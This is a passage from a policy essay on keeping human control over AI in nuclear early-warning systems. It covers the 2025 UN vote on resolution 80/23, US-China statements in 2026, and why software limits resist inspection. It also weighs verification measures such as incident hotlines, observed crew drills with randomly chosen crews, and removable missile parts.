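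Because the demand applies to whole systems, it covers warning assessment more clearly than most national promises do. The Assembly also listed "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design" among the technical limitations of AI, but automation bias is mainly a problem in the person who reads the output. A state could respond to this passage by correcting its training data and do nothing about officers who accept whatever the software outputs.

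The General Assembly resolution on human control over nuclear command passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although seven of them had already promised some version of human control.

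*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond command and control, and did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

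The Western objection is accurate, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament. The United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records much the same criticism from two states without nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, although it wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and on what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. The lack of a paragraph about benefits therefore seems a weak reason to vote no. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had already made the text much less ambitious to win those states over, and that they had still refused to support it.

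Russia's argument is weaker because the discussion it wanted the nuclear states to have first does not appear to be happening. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice.

The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. It had supported a similar one a year earlier (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). This time the American delegation warned of centralised global control over a critical technology and called UN attempts to determine AI's future a "gross violation of national sovereignty" (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025). A government that holds this view is unlikely to accept UN rules on its warning systems, although the United States didn't give it as the reason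 for opposing 80/23.

In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control and specifically warned that AI in early-warning systems could raise the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The most explicit text on early warning therefore comes from states without nuclear weapons.

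### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China returned to the subject when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. In China's account, "AI must be kept under human control". In its account, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence"), with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The arrangements include no verification or enforcement.

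The Chinese sentence is broader than the 2024 agreement because it applies to all AI, but it is also vaguer. A Chinese official could cite it in a discussion of either chatbots or missile warning.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account again called for human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

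If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement could matter a good deal for early warning, because an officer's judgement that an attack is under way is arguably a military decision. But "involved" could mean as little as pressing a button to acknowledge an alert. One word can matter a lot, as the difference between "informing" and "advising" shows, and this agreement has no agreed wording to examine. The two governments may not understand what their leaders said in the same way. The 2024 sentence remains the firmest text between them on nuclear weapons.

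### Why inspectors can't check software

Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that states should rely on restraining themselves. In earlier arms control, each side could see most of what the other had agreed to limit, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction and observe missile tests. AI developers work indoors, mostly on civilian products. Inspectors couldn't tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and Lin thinks a determined host could fairly easily disguise that code's purpose.

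Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American warning centre to confirm that no AI model there estimates the chance of an attack. Their hosts show them a program and all its code. The inspectors need to know that this is the program the centre normally uses. They could compute a digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, but they would have to trust the computer that calculates it. They also need to know that nobody will install a different program after they leave, which might take minutes, whereas building a missile silo takes months or years. The forbidden model could also be in another building, where an analyst phones its estimate to the watch officers.

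Nominal control makes verification harder than Lin's argument implies. Even inspectors who understood every line of the code wouldn't know how often officers reject the software's advice. A promise of real human control is partly a promise about how people behave during an alarm, which inspectors are unlikely to witness.

An inspection thorough enough to be convincing would also endanger the host state. If the inspectors' government had a copy of the warning model, it could try millions of inputs until it found one that made the model mistake a missile for sunlight. Counting warheads doesn't carry this risk, because the warheads remain just as effective afterward.

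Lin seems right that nobody could verify such limits with high confidence. But how much confidence a rival needs depends on what the other side would gain by cheating. Lin makes the argument mainly about AI that would help one side destroy the other's forces, such as software for finding submarines. Cheating on a ban on such AI could win a war, so a rival would want near-certainty. A state that secretly let its officers approve an AI's warnings without checking them would save a few minutes and some salaries, but it would be more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. It has much less reason to cheat, so weaker evidence might be enough. The exception is a state so afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike that the minutes saved seem worth the risk.

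### What weaker evidence is worth

A measure should reassure a rival only if a state that keeps its promise is more likely to agree to it than a state that breaks its promise. Almost any state can publish a statement about human control, so rivals learn very little from the statement alone.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state's officers really check AI warnings, and it asks to send observers to an exercise. States whose officers do check would agree 60% of the time, and other states 20% of the time. If the state agrees, the odds triple and the chance rises to 75%. If it refuses, the chance falls to 33%. That drop is fairly small because states whose officers do check may also refuse, to protect other secrets. A second measure that was just as informative would raise 75% to 90%, but only if faking the first didn't make it easier to fake the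 second. Officers face a similar problem when two sensors agree, because both could be wrong for the same reason.

Published doctrine and test standards are the easiest measure to fake, but they become more informative when outsiders can compare them with what a government buys. The Pentagon's public request for a system that turns sensor data into alerts within five seconds, some of them for fully automated workflows, gives other countries a reason to ask what "informing" means in practice. This comparison works much better for the United States than for China or Russia, which publish less about their purchases. Published rules are also useful domestically, because an officer or a congressional committee can cite them when a programme breaks them. The Pentagon has recently become less open, withdrawing its test office's annual reports from public view.

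Sharing information about past failures would be more valuable, since each country's false alarms endanger the other. If an American filter mistook some new kind of reflection for a missile, a Russian filter might do the same, and the United States would be safer if Russian engineers knew. There is a precedent for this openness in the report that two US senators published within months of the false alarms of June 1980, which described the faulty chip and gave the times of the alerts and the number of conferences that officers had held. A state could still hide its worst failures. Describing an error might also help an enemy reproduce it, so engineers should fix the fault before describing it.

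Governments have used channels like the incident channel agreed in September before. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose role later grew to include cyber incidents, and President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference. War on the Rocks also reports that in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, false AI-generated intelligence nearly set off a war between the United States and China. A quick question to the other side might be useful in a case like that.

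During a missile alarm, a simple denial would be weak evidence, because a state that had launched an attack would deny it too. A specific message would be much better, such as "We launched a research rocket from this site at 02:10, and it will land in this part of the ocean by 02:31." Radar crews can check that within minutes. The message also has to reach them, which Norway's notice failed to do in 1995. A channel that ends in a foreign ministry would probably be too slow.

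If a false warning led American bomber crews to start their engines, as one did in June 1980, an officer could also use the channel to admit that software had caused the alarm and to report that the crews were standing down. A rival might suspect a trick, but it could check by satellite whether the bombers stayed where they were.

Demonstrations come closest to testing human control itself. Foreign observers could watch a crew in a replica of a warning centre respond to invented data that included a false alarm from the AI. A state could cheat by sending its best crew, so the observers should choose crews at random from the full roster. If only 10 of a country's 100 crews had learned to question the AI, the chance that three randomly chosen crews would all have learned to do so is less than 1 in 1,000 (10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98). If 50 had, the chance would be about 12%, so this method is better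 at exposing a state that has trained only a few crews than one that has trained half of them. It avoids part of Lin's problem, because a state can replace a program in minutes but can't retrain 90 crews overnight. It can't show how those crews or a president would behave in a real crisis.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. If the firebreak is software, Lin's objection applies, since a rival couldn't tell whether it worked or whether someone had removed it. A physical barrier is easier to check. If a silo-based missile can't launch until a crew brings and installs a missing part, inspectors can confirm that the part is missing, and satellites might detect the crew's arrival.

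This proves that no computer can launch the missile alone, but nominal control is a different problem, because a misled president could still order crews to fit the part. If fitting it takes hours, though, the officers would have time to discover the mistake, and a rival could confirm that they had that time. Time is probably the only requirement of real control that another country could verify in this way. The measure suits silos, where the pressure to launch quickly is greatest, much better than submarines, which inspectors can't visit at sea without revealing where they are. In a crisis, both sides might also rush to refit the parts.

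War on the Rocks notes that states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. States may therefore drop these measures just when others need them most, although doing so would be a warning. Binding limits look even less likely for now. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in another.

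### What states could safely reveal

States have good reasons for some of the secrecy. An enemy that knew a warning system's detection rate could estimate how likely an attack is to go unnoticed. If it knew the time between an alarm and the president's conference, it could work out how fast an attack would have to be, and if it knew who takes over when the president dies, it would know whom else to kill. States keep other secrets to protect their reputations, since admitting to frequent false alarms might make them look weak or dangerous. Some governments may also want rivals to believe that they would retaliate almost automatically.

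Little of this applies to the basic facts about human control.

| Measure | Fairly safe to reveal | Better kept secret | What a rival still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and test standards | Which steps need a person, and which kinds of test the software must pass | Test scenarios and detailed results | Whether anyone follows the rules |
| Exchanges on failures | What went wrong and how officers noticed, after a fix | Sensor settings and unfixed faults | Which failures the state left out |
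| Incident channel | Times and paths of test launches, and false alarms that caused visible alerts | How the sensors detected or missed something | Whether a message is true, unless sensors can check it |
| Demonstrations | How randomly chosen crews handle invented data | Real displays and the timing of the leader's conference | How people would behave in a crisis |
| Physical separation | Missing parts in silo-based missiles | Submarine positions and launch codes | Whether someone has misled the leader |

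A government could begin by answering a few yes-or-no questions. Do its officers receive data from at least one sensor that AI has not processed? Does someone tell the leader which judgements came from AI? Do crews practise with wrong AI warnings? An enemy would gain very little from the answers, and might be less inclined to try to fool the AI if it knew that a separate radar crew also reported to the same conference.

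Openness is riskier for some states than for others. Britain and France have no silo-based missiles that they might need to launch quickly, so they could probably answer all three questions and describe their procedures in some detail. The United States and Russia have more to protect, but each also has the most to gain from knowing that the other's officers would catch a false alarm. If North Korea or Pakistan admitted that its warning system was slow or unreliable, it could invite the attack it fears. That risk lends some support to Pakistan's complaint that resolution 80/23 overlooked differences in what nuclear states can disclose, but it hardly justifies refusing to say whether crews practise with false alarms.
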